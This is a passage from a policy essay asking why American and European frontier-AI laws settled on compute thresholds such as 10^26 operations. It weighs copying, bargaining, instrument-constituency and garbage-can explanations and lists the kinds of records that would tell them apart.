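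Supporters of the weaker version also acknowledge a limit to it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* applies it mainly to rules such as registration, where covering a harmless model imposes little burden. For rules that stop a company from deploying a model, it calls for careful cost-benefit analysis and criteria that officials can change. That reasoning fits SB 53 well but is a poor fit for the Treasury's outright ban on some investments.

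### Copying to spare firms conflicting rules

Later lawmakers may have matched earlier texts so that companies would face one definition. If so, we would expect them to have repeated wording they did not need for their own purposes, and amendments to have brought the texts closer together.

New York's 2026 amendment, in the text published by the New York State Senate, repealed the original article and replaced it with one modelled on California's. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the new definition of a frontier model as copied almost word for word from California's. Governor Kathy Hochul's reason, given in a statement quoted in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025), was that the law would create "a unified benchmark" among the leading technology states.

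New York matched California on who is covered but kept different rules on much of what those developers must do, as one would expect if the aim was a shared definition. Its deadline for reporting incidents is shorter, and a repeat violation can cost $3 million, three times California's limit. Large developers must also register every two years and help fund a new regulator, which can write further rules.

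For consistency, New York gave up its clause on distilled models, which addressed a weakness of compute thresholds. It also dropped a spending test that, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, would have covered a different and possibly broader set of companies.

Copying explains how 10^26 spread among the states better than any other account, but it cannot explain where the number came from. It also does not explain what happened in Europe, where the EU's draft of 28 November 2023 had the same threshold as Biden's month-old order, but the negotiators then moved away from it.

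### Groups organised around a tool

The sociologists Jan-Peter Voß and Arno Simons studied emissions trading and noticed that its promoters agreed on little except the tool. They called such a group an instrument constituency. Its members can include academics, consultants, officials, companies and campaigners, united by loyalty to one policy tool.

Béland and Howlett (2016), in *How Solutions Chase Problems*, distinguish these groups from two better-known kinds. Experts who share an understanding of a problem form an epistemic community, and politicians and interest groups who share political beliefs form an advocacy coalition. Their clearest example is pension privatisation, which replaces guaranteed state pensions with personal savings accounts. After Chile adopted it in the early 1980s, economists, think tanks and, from 1994, the World Bank promoted it in country after country, often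 regardless of the state of the existing system. When ageing populations became a prominent worry, they presented privatisation as the answer. The campaign weakened after new experts joined the World Bank and its leadership grew more critical.

This account keeps the garbage-can claim that solutions can come before problems, but replaces chance meetings with organised effort. If it is right, the same people should turn up at each adoption, offering the same tool. Piross, writing on the concept in the journal *Intersections*, adds that as experts concentrate on one instrument they may explore fewer alternatives, and governments end up with too much of it.

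A small, overlapping group promoted the compute threshold, and two of SB 53's sponsors came back to Sacramento in 2026 with another rule based on compute.

Yet they seem more committed to a worry about powerful AI than to a tool. Anderljung and colleagues, like Heim and Koessler, gave compute a limited part in a larger system of rules, and Sara Hooker, who contributed to *Frontier AI Regulation*, became the threshold's best-known critic. SB 53's sponsors also changed the measure when the danger changed. By Béland and Howlett's definitions, the group looks more like an epistemic community than an instrument constituency. The evidence for instrument constituencies is also modest. Béland and Howlett say they use their cases to show that such groups exist, not to make a strict causal argument.

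### Trading numbers

Lawmakers who disagree about principles can still bargain over a number. If bargaining explains the threshold, the number should change during negotiations in return for something else, without new evidence about danger.

The EU case fits this explanation better than any other. As the threshold fell tenfold, developers of ordinary models escaped the duty to evaluate them. Cohen and colleagues were also describing a different setting, in which people settle problems without explicit bargaining, goals are unclear, and participants come and go. The three EU institutions had written positions and met to strike a deal, so they match that setting poorly. The theory's conditions are therefore weakest in the EU case, even though it shows the clearest deadline effect.

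In the United States, the compute threshold hardly changed. SB 1047, SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act all use 10^26 operations. California's legislators bargained over the revenue test, the maximum penalty and the audits instead.

A compute threshold is rather awkward to compromise on. People think of it in powers of ten, so the natural midpoint between 10^25 and 10^26 is 10^25.5, or about 3.2 × 10^25, but every enacted threshold is a whole power of ten. Two sides that are one power of ten apart therefore have to choose one figure or the other. A sum of money can go up by any amount, which may be why American legislators bargained over dollars.

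### Bendor, Moe and Shotts against the theory

The garbage-can theory also has problems unrelated to AI. In *Recycling the Garbage Can*, Bendor, Moe and Shotts (2001) re-ran the 1972 computer model and found that its decision-makers moved in lockstep, whereas the verbal theory describes loose, accidental meetings. They concluded that the simulation and the verbal theory were incompatible, that the verbal theory alone was too weak a basis for scientific progress, and that later work had made many of the problems worse.

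The fault comes from the rule that sends every decision-maker and every problem to the choice closest to completion, so they tend to end up in the same place. Fioretti and Lomi (2008) explain in *An Agent-Based Representation of the Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* that when the problems leave a choice, the people leave too, but the energy they have already spent on it stays, so the program records a decision with nobody present. The model's striking figures, such as the small share of choices that resolved a problem, depend partly on this quirk.

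Johan Olsen, one of the three original authors, replied that the design was deliberate and meant to convey how members of an organisation keep meeting the same problems. Fioretti and Lomi disagreed, because a result that the programmer builds in is not a finding. They accepted the technical criticism and wrote a new model in which participants, problems, solutions and choice opportunities move at random, and a decision is made only when the right ones meet.

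Five of the eight original results held up, including the main one, that most decisions solve no problem. The other three did not, including the finding that important problems get solved first. The main result held at every setting tested, even with 400 problems to 100 participants, which should have favoured solving some problems.

Decisions that solve a problem are rarer mainly because they need four things to meet, while decisions without a problem need only three. Suppose each kind of thing has an independent one-in-five chance of being at a given spot. The first three meet without a problem with probability 0.2³ × 0.8 = 0.0064, and all four meet with probability 0.2⁴ = 0.0016, a quarter as often. The rebuilt model shows that the theory's conclusion follows from random encounters, but it cannot show that legislatures work that way, which is the point in dispute for AI law.

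Evidence on whether people behave as the garbage-can model assumes is mixed. *Relining the garbage can of organizational decision-making* (Glynn, Greve and Rao, 2020) describes a laboratory experiment by Knudsen and colleagues in which participants chose as the 1972 model assumed 57% of the time and did the opposite 34% of the time. Moving at random solved problems better than either the participants or the model did. In Glynn and colleagues' own model, problems wait in a queue, and an organisation that drops problems after a long wait works faster but resolves fewer of them. Legislators made a similar trade-off when they passed frontier AI laws without settling how much compute is dangerous.

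The critics later built garbage-can models themselves. In Bendor and Shotts's *Chance, Preferences, and Predictions in Garbage Can Theory* (2012), outcomes depend on how much people's preferences conflict, what they pay attention to and how often they make mistakes. In one model, timing produced a pattern of its own, but only where preferences also shaped events. If that holds for real institutions, the EU's deadline and its bargain together explain the 10^25 threshold, and it is a mistake to ask which one caused it.

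None of these exercises tests Kingdon's version, which is based on interviews rather than a simulation and is the most relevant to AI policy. But the complaint that the verbal theory is too loose applies to his version as well.

### Good decisions from a messy process

Even if the theory were right about the threshold, the law could still be a good one. Cohen and colleagues conceded that the process "does not resolve problems well", but added that it lets an organisation make decisions, and solve some problems, when its members disagree about goals and are preoccupied with other things.

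Levine gives two further reasons. The first is that a programme's success usually depends a lot on the people who carry it out, so it helps to have advocates committed enough to see an idea through. The second is that although people often invent reasons for what they already want, listeners are fairly good at judging those reasons. The second reason depends on listeners pushing back, as Google, Cohere and Newsom did on the compute threshold.

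In *Adaptive Rationality, Garbage Cans, and the Policy Process*, Ganz (2021) models when a chaotic legislature does better than a well-meaning central planner. The legislature does better when the results of policies are hard to predict, legislators are only modestly polarised, and members come and go. AI policy meets the first condition, but American party politics may not meet the second. The benefit also depends on different bodies trying different policies. Europe's 10^25 threshold, Michigan's spending test and New York's distillation clause were experiments of this kind, though New York ended its own by copying California.

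A decision reached this way is safer if someone has to review it later. New York's new office must publish a yearly report from 2028, including any updates it recommends to the law, and California's first review comes sooner.

### Telling the explanations apart

Most of the evidence so far consists of finished texts, and several explanations predict the same text. Drafts, memos and rejected options would distinguish between these explanations.

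| Explanation | Record that would support it | Record that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Garbage can | Officials inserted an existing number late, without discussing the harm | Officials compared compute with other tests for that harm |
| Functional fit | A calculation links an amount of compute to a dangerous ability | Officials kept the number after learning that the harm did not grow with scale |
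| Copying | Drafters cited an earlier law, or companies' requests for one definition | Drafters reached the same number independently |
| Instrument constituency | The same advisers proposed compute for each new problem | Those advisers proposed other tools when the problem changed |
| Bargaining | Negotiators exchanged a higher or lower number for other provisions | The number never came up in negotiations |

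For the EU, the most useful record would show who proposed each figure between 10^21 and 10^26 and what they wanted in return. For Biden's order, it would be any note explaining why officials chose 10^26 over 5 × 10^25. Interviews could help, but people tend to make their reasons sound neater afterwards, so documents from the time are better evidence.

Copying is the easiest to measure. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) counts the exact five-, eight- and ten-word strings that states' school guidance documents share, and gives an example of wording that West Virginia and Utah share with a template from the group TeachAI. These counts do not show who copied whom, but the dates of bills usually do. Researchers could run the same comparison on every frontier-AI bill since 2023 to see whether the definitions overlap more than the duties.

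The California Department of Technology's first report on SB 53's definitions, due by 1 January 2027, will be a test of these explanations. Officials now know that some Claude models that advanced the frontier used less than 10^26 operations. If they recommend a new criterion because of such models, that would favour functional fit. If they keep 10^26 to match Congress, that would favour copying. If they keep it without giving a reason, that would be the best American evidence so far for the garbage-can theory.
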